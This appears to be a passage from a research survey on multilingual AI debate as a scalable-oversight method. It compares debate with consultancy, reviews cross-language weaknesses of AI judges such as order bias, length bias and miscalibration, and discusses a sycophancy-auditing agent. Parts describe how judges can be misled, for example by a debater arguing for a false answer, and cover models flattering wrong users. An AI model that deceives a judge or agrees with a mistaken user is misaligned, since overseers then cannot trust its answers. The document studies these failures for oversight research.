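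### What counts as a single-expert baseline?

A "single-expert baseline" could be the expert's own answer, with no judge, or the judge's answer after open consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues tested and Adhikari and Lapata used. Both differ from standard consultancy, in which the expert is assigned an answer to argue for.

Debate can appear to win or lose depending on the baseline. The invented judge from the first section is right 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 46% of the time when the consultant is wrong. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time after debate, and all three figures stay the same however well the expert knows the answers.

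| Baseline (invented example) | Accuracy if the expert is right 80% of the time | Debate's lead (points) | Accuracy if the expert is right 60% of the time | Debate's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own answer, no judge | 80.0% | 0.0 | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| Expert argues for its own answer | 81.2% | −1.2 | 72.4% | 7.6 |
| Expert argues for an assigned answer | 68.0% | 12.0 | 68.0% | 12.0 |

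A gain over single experts in a low-resource language may show mainly that the experts are often wrong in that language. For example, if debate is 80% accurate in both English and Amharic, but the expert is right 80% of the time in English and 60% in Amharic, debate's lead over the expert grows from zero to 20 points even though the debates are no better in Amharic. Debate's advantage over standard consultancy is 12 points in both languages.

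The judge's accuracy also depends on trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, says consultancy can cause automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. When experts defend their own answers, trusting them more makes the judge more accurate where the experts are usually right and less accurate where they are usually wrong.

The two kinds of consultancy become more alike when the experimenters keep only questions on which the two experts disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right, so if each acts as consultant, the judge hears a correct expert half the time, as in standard consultancy. But the incorrect expert is defending its own mistake, not an answer it was told to defend. On multiple-choice questions both experts can be wrong, so the judge hears a correct expert at most half the time.

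Adhikari and Lapata's consultancy is therefore closer to the standard version than it first appears, at least on yes-or-no questions. The same may be true of Ranaldi and Ranaldi's baseline if their single experts argued before the judge on the disputed questions, but not if the baseline was an expert's accuracy without a judge.

### How keeping only disagreements changes accuracy

When both experts make the same mistake, there is no debate, so the judge cannot correct it. Accuracy on the disputed questions leaves out these shared mistakes. It also leaves out the easy questions that both experts get right, so it can be much lower than accuracy on the whole test. For example, Molmo-O was right on 70.1%, 40.0% and 38.4% of the questions in the three test sets, but on only 30.7% of the disputed questions.

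The share of disputed questions can also differ between languages. In an invented example, two experts answer the same 1,000 questions in English and in language L. They agree on 800 in English and are right on 720 of those, but agree on only 500 in L and are right on 350. The judge resolves 75% of the disputes correctly in both languages, which adds 150 correct answers in English and 375 in L. Accuracy on the whole test is therefore 87.0% in English and 72.5% in L.

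If consultancy would have resolved 65% of the disputes in either language, debate has a 10-point advantage in both. But across the whole test, debate adds 20 correct answers in English and 50 in L, because L has more disputes to resolve.

The disputed questions also differ between the two languages. Many of the 500 in L may be easy questions that one expert misread, while the 200 in English are probably hard. Comparing the two sets therefore mixes the effect of language with that of difficulty, even if every question is translated well. Experimenters could avoid this by using the questions disputed in English for every language. But the experts might agree on some of those questions in L, and the experimenters would then have to assign one expert an answer other than its own.

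### Questioning a single model

Pucci and Ranaldi (2025), in *Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent*, published results for individual languages, but their system, X-Agent, has no opposing debaters. It checks for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. In one example, a user says China was the strongest country at the 2024 Olympics and asks who won the most medals. The model answers China. An auditing model then prompts the first model to cite official data for this answer and to check whether it merely repeats the user's belief. The first model replies that it had no evidence and changes its answer to the United States.

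The auditor questions the model for three rounds, summarises its reasoning and writes a corrected answer with an explanation. It uses only the conversation in analytic mode, but can also search documents or the web in agentic mode.

X-Agent is closer to cross-examination than to debate. The auditor questions one model about its answer, and no second expert argues for a different one. The auditor also decides the final answer, so no other model can expose its mistakes. X-Agent is more like consultancy, because the judge in a consultancy can also question a single model. But the auditor was Qwen3-32B, and four of the five models it questioned had only 8 billion parameters. In most cases, therefore, a stronger model was checking a weaker one, whereas debate is meant to help a weaker judge check stronger models.

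Pucci and Ranaldi tested X-Agent on MGSM-Symbolic, a multilingual set of mathematics problems that they chose to reduce the risk of memorised answers. The table shows, in order, accuracy on the plain questions, on the same questions with a false hint ("I believe that the answer is…"), and after an audit of the answers to the hinted questions. The language gap is accuracy in English minus accuracy in Swahili, in percentage points.

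| Model | English | Swahili | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 → 63.0 → 84.8 | 70.4 → 30.0 → 71.0 | 12.8 → 33.0 → 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.0 → 58.2 → 76.8 | 55.6 → 26.8 → 55.6 | 20.4 → 31.4 → 21.2 |
| R1-Llama-3-8B | 78.2 → 56.0 → 80.0 | 57.4 → 24.8 → 58.2 | 20.8 → 31.2 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 → 58.0 → 77.0 | 56.2 → 27.4 → 56.4 | 20.8 → 30.6 → 20.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.8 → 57.0 → 79.2 | 57.8 → 22.0 → 57.6 | 20.0 → 35.0 → 21.6 |

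The false hint lowered every model's score more in Swahili than in English. GPT-4o's score fell by 20.2 points in English and 40.4 in Swahili. Pucci and Ranaldi suggest that models are more sycophantic in lower-resource languages because they are less capable in them. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so script cannot explain the larger drop.

Pucci and Ranaldi conclude that X-Agent narrows the gap between English and other languages. It closed the extra gap that the hint had caused, but after the audit the gap on the plain questions was still within 2 points of its original size for every model.

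A consultant arguing for a wrong answer puts pressure on a judge much as the hint does. If AI judges resist that pressure less well in Swahili than in English, debate's advantage over consultancy could be larger in Swahili. This is only an inference, because Pucci and Ranaldi did not run a debate.

The second multilingual test was BorderLines, which has questions about which of two countries a disputed territory belongs to. Pucci and Ranaldi used 50 questions in English and 50 in the languages of the countries involved. A correct answer named the country that controls the territory. GPT-4o answered 75% correctly in English and 60% in the other languages. A false hint reduced these scores to 36% and 28%. After an audit in analytic mode, the scores were 85% and 84%, and with searching they were 99% and 98%.

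The gap did not close for Qwen3-8B. It was 5 points on the plain questions and 7 after an audit without searching. The samples are also too small to measure such gaps. With 50 questions per group, even GPT-4o's original 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. Some of the published percentages, including 75% and 99%, could not come from a single pass over 50 questions.

The design of the hints may have inflated the gains on BorderLines, because the user's suggestion was always wrong and each question offered two countries. An auditor that always rejected the suggestion would be right every time, in any language. On mathematics problems, rejecting a wrong number does not reveal the right one, and the audit did little more than restore the original accuracy. To separate good judgement from distrust of the user, researchers would need to include correct hints.

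### Discussions that aim for agreement

Many experiments use the word "debate" for a discussion in which models try to reach a common answer. Elasky and colleagues distinguish these discussions, which often end in a majority vote, from debates in which participants try to convince a judge. The discussions can improve answers, but they don't test whether a weak judge can oversee stronger models.

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) gave two models about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to decide whether the characters' behaviour followed a stated social norm, broke it or did neither. Each model answered, commented on the other's answer and then gave a final answer. If they still disagreed, a third model acted as judge, reading the exchange and deciding.

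Ki and colleagues tested 21 pairings of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Alone, the models were right 63.5% to 70.7% of the time. After discussion and judging, the pairings averaged 76.3%, which was less accurate than the judge, Gemma-2-27B, answering alone (79.2%). Two pairings reached 79.7%.

Discussion also made accuracy slightly more even across cultures. Ki and colleagues divided accuracy for each cultural group by accuracy for the English-speaking group, so a ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. The average ratio was 0.960 for single models and 0.972 after discussion. For stories from the African-Islamic group, the ratio rose from 0.937 to 0.952. These figures compare cultures, not languages, and a model can know a country's customs without reading its language well. The experiment also had no consultancy condition. For both reasons, it does not measure A(L).

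Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did vary the language in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, asking 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese. They had five copies of a model discuss the questions from Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian perspectives, and compared this with direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and ordinary discussion between models. They measured the share of responses that AI judges found free of cultural bias. An unbiased response can still be factually wrong, so the results don't show how accurate judges were. The study again did not include consultancy.

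Two other multilingual studies analyze what models write in debates rather than whether a judge finds the right answer. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata) uses 8,400 debate prompts in seven languages, including Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin, to look for stereotypes. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) examines repetition in six languages.

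*Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) reports results in nine languages on a task with a correct answer for each item. Groups of models identified the emotions in a text, and one configuration scored best in seven of the languages. That configuration included models with additional training on labelled examples, while the single-model baselines had no such training, so the researchers do not credit the whole gain to having several different models work together. A multilingual debate experiment would have the same problem if its debaters had been trained in a language and its consultants had not.

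## How much less reliable are AI judges in other languages?

AI judges are usually less accurate in other languages than in English, but the loss depends on the judge and the language. In tests published in 2026, four judges lost between 3 and 6 percentage points in Chinese, and a smaller judge lost about 15 points in Swahili but none in Hindi. These judges all compared or graded written answers and none judged debates, so we can only infer how their mistakes would affect debate's accuracy advantage.

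### Choosing between two answers

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on a task similar to a debate judge's, choosing between two answers. The judges included GPT-5.1, a more recent model than most studies of this kind use. The exam questions came from MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer in the language of the question, then saw the same pair again in the opposite order. On average, the judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than chance.

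The judges chose between two answers without seeing any arguments, so the results reflect their knowledge in each language as well as their reading ability. If a judge has less knowledge in Yoruba than in English, a good debate could improve its accuracy more in Yoruba, provided it can follow the arguments. The gap between languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects like psychology, business and economics, so switching languages may reduce accuracy less in debates on technical questions.

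Two smaller projects measured order consistency as well as accuracy. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 items, each with two responses, one of which follows an instruction better than the other. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the items into Chinese and was told to preserve every mistake. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested whether one judge could pick good answers over damaged copies of them. A program made the copies by dropping or shuffling sentences, altering numbers, removing names or adding repetition.

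The first four rows of the table are Yin's results and the last three are KC's. The last column shows how far accuracy exceeds 50% in the other language, divided by how far it exceeds 50% in English. Because the two tests differ in difficulty, only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Judge | Other language | Accuracy: English → other | Order consistency: English → other | Above-chance accuracy kept |
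|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Chinese | 90.5% → 87.8% | 90.7% → 88.5% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chinese | 87.8% → 83.7% | 89.7% → 84.0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chinese | 78.9% → 74.3% | 86.4% → 84.7% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Chinese | 78.8% → 72.8% | 85.0% → 83.3% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hindi | 81.5% → 83.5% | 63% → 67% | 106% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.5% → 77.0% | 63% → 64% | 86% |
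| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 81.5% → 66.0% | 63% → 48% | 51% |

Translation into Chinese changed between 11.1% and 14.4% of verdicts. About as many changed in English when the two responses swapped places. Translation made GPT-4.1 Mini less accurate, changing about 10% of its judgments from right to wrong and only 4% from wrong to right. Order consistency (the share of verdicts that stay the same after a swap) fell further, to an average of 82%, when the text mixed Chinese with English terms, as technical writing in Chinese often does.

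Translation errors may explain some of the changed verdicts. An automatic check flagged 19 items for problems such as missing numbers or severe shortening, and with those items removed, the judges still changed between 9.8% and 13.8% of their verdicts in Chinese. But no bilingual reader checked the whole set, and if a translation fixed the flaws in the worse response, a good judge would look wrong.

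The Swahili result is more dramatic but less certain. The judge's order consistency was 48%, about what it would get by tossing a coin. It didn't strongly favor either position, so its verdicts were mostly unstable rather than biased. KC used only ten original answers per language, which gave 100 comparisons, each judged in both orders. Even if all 100 were independent, the 15-point gap in order consistency between English and Swahili would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The judge was also a compressed version of a small, older model.

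The same test revealed a bias towards long answers. When the damaged copy was longer only because it repeated itself, the judge preferred it in 3 of 40 judgments in English, 7 of 40 in both Arabic and Swahili, and 10 of 40 in Hindi. These counts are too small to rank the languages.

Larger and newer judges also favour longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with human preferences in seven languages, among them Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba. Ten of the twelve chose the longer response more often than people did, and the strength of this preference varied by language and by the quality being assessed. Judges could also give reasons that fully supported a verdict contradicting the human one, so a coherent explanation is poor evidence that a judge chose well. The researchers translated only 20 instructions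 into each language, and they measured agreement with human preferences rather than whether judges found the true answer.

Judges can also be biased when the two answers are in different languages. When the question and one answer were in English and the other answer was not, most of the judges that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested tended to prefer the English answer. When Yin had judges compare a good English response with its Chinese translation, they mostly declared a tie, but when they picked one, they chose the Chinese version more often. A debate in which the two sides argue in different languages could therefore be unfair to either side, depending on the judge.

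### Do judges reach the same verdict in every language?

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) directly tested whether five AI judges were consistent when given the same material in different languages. The judges decided whether each answer was correct or rated its quality from 1 to 5. The material covered 25 languages and five tasks: questions about a text, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges, all now old models, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which was built for multilingual use.

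Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for several raters who classify the same items. They treated the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters that agree, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would agree if every rater gave verdicts at random in the observed proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. For yes-or-no verdicts, the averages across the five tasks ranged from 0.16 for Llama-3.3 to 0.34 for GPT-4o. Agreement with English verdicts was generally higher in European languages such as Spanish and German than in languages such as Telugu.

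A kappa of 0.3 sounds worse than it is, because every answer Fu and Liu showed the judges was correct. A judge that approves nearly everything will give the same verdict in two languages nearly every time, but its kappa can still be low because chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers to questions about a text, so chance agreement was 0.977² + 0.023², or 95.5%. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96.1% of the time. On summaries, GPT-4o had a much higher kappa of 0.54, but its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time.

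Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, saw the same collapse of kappa in their data and attributed it to the correction for chance. Even so, the inconsistency Fu and Liu found is real. In mathematics, GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct answers, and its verdicts in two languages differed about 20% of the time. But the test cannot measure how well a judge rejects wrong answers, which is half of a debate judge's job.

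Asking GPT-4o for an explanation made its grades more consistent across languages in the two tasks where Fu and Liu tried it. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and Aya's multilingual training gave it no clear advantage. Training models specifically to judge may work better. The judges in *mR3* (Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on 72 languages, beat gpt-oss-120B, a model up to nine times their size, on multilingual tests of judging.

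### Do judges give higher scores in some languages?

A judge can rank answers well and still score more generously in one language than in another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) showed this by testing judges on the same responses in 23 languages. The judges were four language models that graded from 1 to 5 and four reward models, which are trained to give each response a numerical score. They scored the worse response from each pair, so a high score was usually a mistake. The language models' average grade was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models' scores tended to be higher for languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (rank correlation −0.81).

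The shift matters most when a fixed score decides whether a response passes. With the same threshold in every language, one reward model accepted 23% of responses on a safety test in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its rankings changed less: it scored the better response at least as high as the worse one in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. Two later judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also scored responses lowest in English and a few other high-resource languages, and highest in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew.

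Accuracy in ranking pairs mostly stayed close to the English level. On chat responses, for example, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 93.0% in English and 91.4% in Hindi. This is better news for debate, where the judge also chooses between two options, but the measure was lenient because it counted equal scores as correct. There were also exceptions, such as a reward model that fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew.

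The title's "lower-resource" is relative. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of judges that read images and text, uses the same 23 languages and classes none of them as low-resource. Judges may behave differently in languages with less data, but the evidence is mixed on whether they score higher or lower than people do. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave higher scores than a human annotator on all four criteria, and on one its average was about ten times the annotator's. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave teaching materials lower scores than native speakers of ten African languages did on most criteria.

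Instructions affect scores as well. Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting four open models as judges in 27 languages, 18 of which they classed as low-resource. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompt 1.2%, and the pairing of judge and prompt 5.6%. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's scores by an average of 0.83 points on the five-point scale but lowered Aya's by an average of 0.32, and by 2.16 in Yoruba. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may have caused part of the drop.

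Mehrabi and colleagues also found that translation scores varied far more among low-resource languages, where the average range was 1.60 points, than among high-resource ones, where it was 0.13. But much of this variation may reflect differences in the quality of the translations, because one data set contained the output of real translation systems, which may be worse in some languages than in others. Language explained 32.5% of the variation in translation scores when that data set was included and 3.0% when it was not.

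### Few studies check judges in low-resource languages

Researchers can detect faults like these by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who speak the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that 650 papers in a large archive of language-technology research mentioned AI judges. Only 33 of them used AI judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and 23 of those 33 compared the judge with human or other reference verdicts in at least one language.

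Some researchers checked their judge only in English. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight of the 33 papers neither compared the judge with reference verdicts nor tested its consistency, and three of those eight used it in low-resource languages. The review team counted classes 0 to 3 of the six-class scale as low-resource. By that definition, 19 papers covered at least one low-resource language, but low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only 8 papers.

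An AI judge's reliability in one language can be a poor guide to its reliability in another. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models comply with harmful requests in African languages. AI judges agreed with people about the responses 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% of the time in Yoruba and Igbo.

No published comparison covers the strongest models of late 2026. Of the four judges Yin tested, the two most accurate in English also lost the least accuracy in Chinese, so results from small or older judges may overstate the loss for better ones. But in debate the judge is weaker than the debaters, so results for small judges remain relevant even as debaters improve.

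### How these faults could affect a debate

The evidence in this section comes from judges that compared or graded answers, so any conclusion about debate is an inference. The same fault in a judge can do more harm under debate than under consultancy, which would shrink debate's advantage, or less harm, which would widen it.

**Sensitivity to order** is likely to harm debate more, because both protocols present two answers in some order but only debate also has two speakers. If a judge favours whichever debater comes second, experimenters can run each debate in both orders and average the results, as Khan and colleagues did. Averaging removes the bias but does not recover the lost information, because a judge that changes its verdict with the order is right once and wrong once. It therefore scores 50% on that question, the same as guessing.

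A judge's preference for longer arguments would also mainly affect debate, because a consultant has no rival to be compared with. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per round, which leaves little room for padding. Without a limit, a debater defending a false answer in Hindi might gain an advantage by repeating itself. If length is unrelated to which side is right, the preference only adds noise to the judge's decisions.

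Miscalibration could do more harm in consultancy than in debate. If a judge is too generous to everything it reads in Hindi, both debaters benefit and the effect largely cancels out. In consultancy the generosity helps the only speaker, whether right or wrong, so debate's advantage could grow, as in the first section's example of a judge that trusts consultants more in another language. The effect doesn't cancel out in formats like the one Elasky and colleagues tested, where the judge approves or rejects a single solution. A generous judge would then approve more wrong solutions under either protocol.

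Missing a rebuttal is the fault most specific to debate, because consultancy has no opposing speaker. In the invented story about the pilot, debater B quotes a line about the patrol and debater A replies that the patrol has already left. A judge that reads each argument separately may find both plausible and prefer the better-written one. None of the studies measured this fault, but Yin noticed something similar in a sample of disagreements. After translation, some judges stopped checking whether a response obeyed a condition in the instruction and rewarded the more fluent or coherent response.

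Three of these faults would tend to reduce debate's advantage and one would tend to increase it. Their relative sizes are unknown, so the advantage could shrink or grow overall.

### A simple model of a judge that loses the thread

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether a judge finds debates harder to follow than consultancies. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the judge follows a transcript with probability r and otherwise guesses between the two answers. If its accuracy on transcripts it follows is a, its overall accuracy is

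accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)/2

The table varies only r. The English figures are the invented ones from the first section, 80% after debate and 68% after consultancy, and the judge is assumed to follow everything in English.

| Illustration | r in debate | r in consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Debate advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 12.0 |
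| Slight loss under both | 0.87 | 0.87 | 76.1% | 65.7% | 10.4 |
| Large loss under both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65.0% | 59.0% | 6.0 |
| Debate harder to follow | 0.5 | 0.9 | 65.0% | 66.2% | −1.2 |
| Consultancy harder to follow | 0.9 | 0.5 | 77.0% | 59.0% | 18.0 |

When r is the same for both protocols, the advantage is r times its English value, so it shrinks but cannot disappear unless the judge understands nothing. The value 0.87 is the average share of above-chance accuracy that Yin's four judges kept in Chinese, and 0.5 is close to the share that KC's judge kept in Swahili. Using these values assumes that judges lose the same share of that accuracy when reading debates as when comparing short answers, which nobody has tested.

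If r differs between debate and consultancy, debate can fall behind. With these English figures, debate stays ahead only if the judge follows debates more than 60% as often as it follows consultancies, because consultancy's 18 points above chance are 60% of debate's 30. This threshold would be 71% with the English accuracies that Michael and colleagues measured (84% for debate and 74% for consultancy) and about 50% with those of Rahman and colleagues (70.1% and 60.0%).

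Debate may well be harder for a judge to follow, since it has two speakers. But in an interactive consultancy the judge also has to write useful questions, which could be harder than following two speakers if it writes the language badly. No experiment has measured r for both protocols in any language.

The model leaves out several ways a judge may respond when it can't follow the argument. The judge may rely on what it already knows and do better than 50%, or follow a misleading cue, such as confident wording, and do worse. Or it may trust the speaker, which is no better than guessing in standard consultancy but can be much better in open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer.

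The model also assumes that a judge understands either fully or not at all, and that failures are spread evenly over the questions. In practice, a judge probably fails to understand most often on difficult questions, where a debate might have helped most, and a weaker judge may fall below the capability level at which debate starts to help. Finally, the model uses the English value of a, which assumes that debaters and consultants argue equally well in every language.

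## Do AI debaters argue as well in other languages?

The strongest models of 2026 answer knowledge questions almost as accurately in most tested languages as in English, while some small models lose more than half their accuracy. Researchers know less about whether models argue as well in other languages. The most detailed comparison covered six high-resource languages and found that arguments resembled earlier ones more closely in Chinese than in English. Apparently no study has tested whether the debater with the right answer wins as often in other languages as in English.

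### What a debater can lose

A debater has to work out the right answer, state it clearly in the language of the debate and catch the flaws in its opponent's argument. A model might lose one of these abilities in a language such as Yoruba and keep the others. For example, it could understand a story but write vague Yoruba, or write well but miss the flaw in its opponent's quotation.

A model's private reasoning may be in a different language from the debate. According to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), open reasoning models overwhelmingly reason in English and switch to the user's language only for the final response. If such a debater read a Swahili argument correctly, it might find a flaw almost as easily as in an English one, but then explain the flaw badly in Swahili.

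### Why an equal loss might not cancel out

A change of language may put the debater for the right answer at a disadvantage, even if both debaters are copies of one model and are weakened equally, because refuting a false claim may take more skill than making it. In the invented story about the pilot, the debater for the wrong answer only has to quote the line about the patrol and say that the pilot is afraid. The debater for the right answer has to see that the quotation is misleading, find the next line and explain why it matters.

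Suppose, in an invented example, that a false claim takes one step and its refutation takes three, and that each step succeeds independently with the same probability. If that probability is 95% in English, the claim succeeds 95% of the time and the refutation 86%. If it falls to 80% in another language, the claim succeeds 80% of the time and the refutation only 51%. Consultancy has no opponent to refute the consultant, so weaker refutations would reduce accuracy in debate but not in consultancy, and debate's advantage would shrink.

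This is a hypothesis, and the opposite is also plausible. A debater defending a false answer has to invent a convincing explanation and keep it consistent for several rounds under attack. If that takes more skill than pointing to the truth, a weaker command of the language would hurt that debater more than the honest one. Verified quotations may also make refutation easier, because the right quotation can show much of what is wrong with a claim even when the debater's own wording is clumsy.

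### Knowledge and reasoning

The gap in knowledge between English and some other languages used to be very large. In 2024, OpenAI published results on a translated test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic.

The best current models now answer exam questions almost as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores on Global MMLU as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% in Hindi, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reaches 96.6%, 94.0% and 87.0% in the same languages. If both models scored 90% in English, Fable would score about 89% in Yoruba and Haiku about 78%.

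Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, found a similar divide between large and small models in Southeast Asian languages. Professional translators put questions into 12 languages, and the researchers told the models to reason in the question's language when answering mathematics and science questions. They classed eight of the languages as low-resource, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Javanese and Ilocano. The table compares English scores with the average for those eight. The reading score measures how closely the words of an answer match those expected from a passage.

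| Model | Mathematics: English → low-resource | Science: English → low-resource | Reading: English → low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 → 96.4 | 86.5 → 86.1 | 87.9 → 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 → 95.4 | 84.9 → 82.6 | 87.1 → 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 → 83.6 | 79.2 → 71.5 | 85.5 → 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 → 36.2 | 68.2 → 49.2 | 71.9 → 37.9 |

The two strongest models in the table lost most on reading, which of these tasks is the closest to debating a hidden text, where a debater has to find the right line. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, because Burmese, Khmer and Lao usually have no spaces between words, so the score depends on how the program divides the text.

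The table also suggests that the difference in ability between debater and judge can be larger in low-resource languages than in English. If Gemini 3.7 Flash debated mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the debater would lead the judge by 6 points in English and by 60 in the low-resource languages. The larger difference would help debate only if the judge could still follow the arguments.

Small gaps between languages are hard to distinguish from noise. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave two models 25 school-test questions in 43 languages, using official human translations. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6% and GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 100% in German but 90.4% in Spanish, tied for its lowest score, and a shortage of Spanish training text can't plausibly explain that. Each question was run five times, but with only 25 questions, each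 one still accounts for 4 percentage points of the score. The languages did not include Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba.

Models do not always reason best in English. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave models the same International Linguistics Olympiad puzzles with instructions in 15 languages. Solvers of these puzzles work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Out of 100 points, Claude 4 scored 24.6 in English and 33.8 in both Spanish and German. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 38.3 in English, 40.9 in Korean and 28.8 in Chinese. Kocmi and colleagues warn that scores might vary as much between repeated runs in a single language as they do between languages.

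The gap between English and other languages is larger on longer tasks than on exams. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest agent tested, did worse in Italian, Japanese and Turkish than in English, and most of the gap remained at the two highest settings for reasoning effort. On tasks that required searching or involved ambiguous requests, its success rate averaged 9.6 points lower than in English. Mistakes can also accumulate over several rounds of debate, so exam scores may understate how much worse a debater does in other languages.

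### Stating the point clearly

A multiple-choice exam in Yoruba does not test whether a model can write Yoruba. In the WMT25 task, people rated the open-ended writing of 16 models in ten languages on a scale from 1 to 7. Every model scored lower for naturalness than for coherence or for following instructions. GPT-4.1 scored 5.94 for naturalness and 6.20 for coherence, and Mistral 7B scored 3.88 and 4.43. These scores are averages across languages, so they do not show how much worse each model writes in other languages than in English. In the translation part of the task, models asked for Egyptian Arabic mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety.

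*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate a text into other languages and back. Most frontier models did well with East Asian, Near Eastern and Central European languages, but quality dropped sharply in low-resource languages. Extra reasoning time didn't reliably help. The test combines reading and writing, so a weakness in either could cause a poor result.

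Awkward writing need not favour either debater if the same model writes for both. It could still harm debate more than consultancy if the answer depends on a fine distinction, such as whether a patrol "is leaving" or "has left". If a debater blurs that distinction, the judge may find both accounts equally plausible.

### Do debaters repeat themselves more in other languages?

In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Huiqian Lai compared the arguments themselves. Lai took 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship and ran a debate on each in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, for a total of 426 debates. Google Translate translated the motions, then AI models and finally a person checked the translations. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 took part in every debate, two on each side. Each model kept the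 same role in all six versions of a motion.

A debate had eight turns: two openings, two rebuttals, two cross-examinations and two closings. Another model, Llama-4-Scout, broke each turn into as many as four arguments. An embedding model then turned the claim in each argument into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings have similar numbers. The score for an argument *a* is its similarity to the closest earlier argument in the same debate:

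r(a) = the largest value of cos(a, b) among all arguments b from earlier turns

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Lai averaged the scores within each turn and repeated the analysis with three embedding models.

Only Chinese differed consistently from English. Similarity was higher in Chinese by 0.047, 0.053 and 0.047 on the three embedding models. The English average on the first model was 0.662. The difference appeared for all four debaters. Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian scored below English on one embedding model and above it on the other two.

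Much of the Chinese difference may come from the measurement. When Lai translated 30 of the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap on the main embedding model fell from 0.047 to 0.009. Translation itself can change the scores, so Lai also translated the matching English debates into Chinese and back. The gap between the two translated sets was 0.014, so a small difference in content seems to remain.

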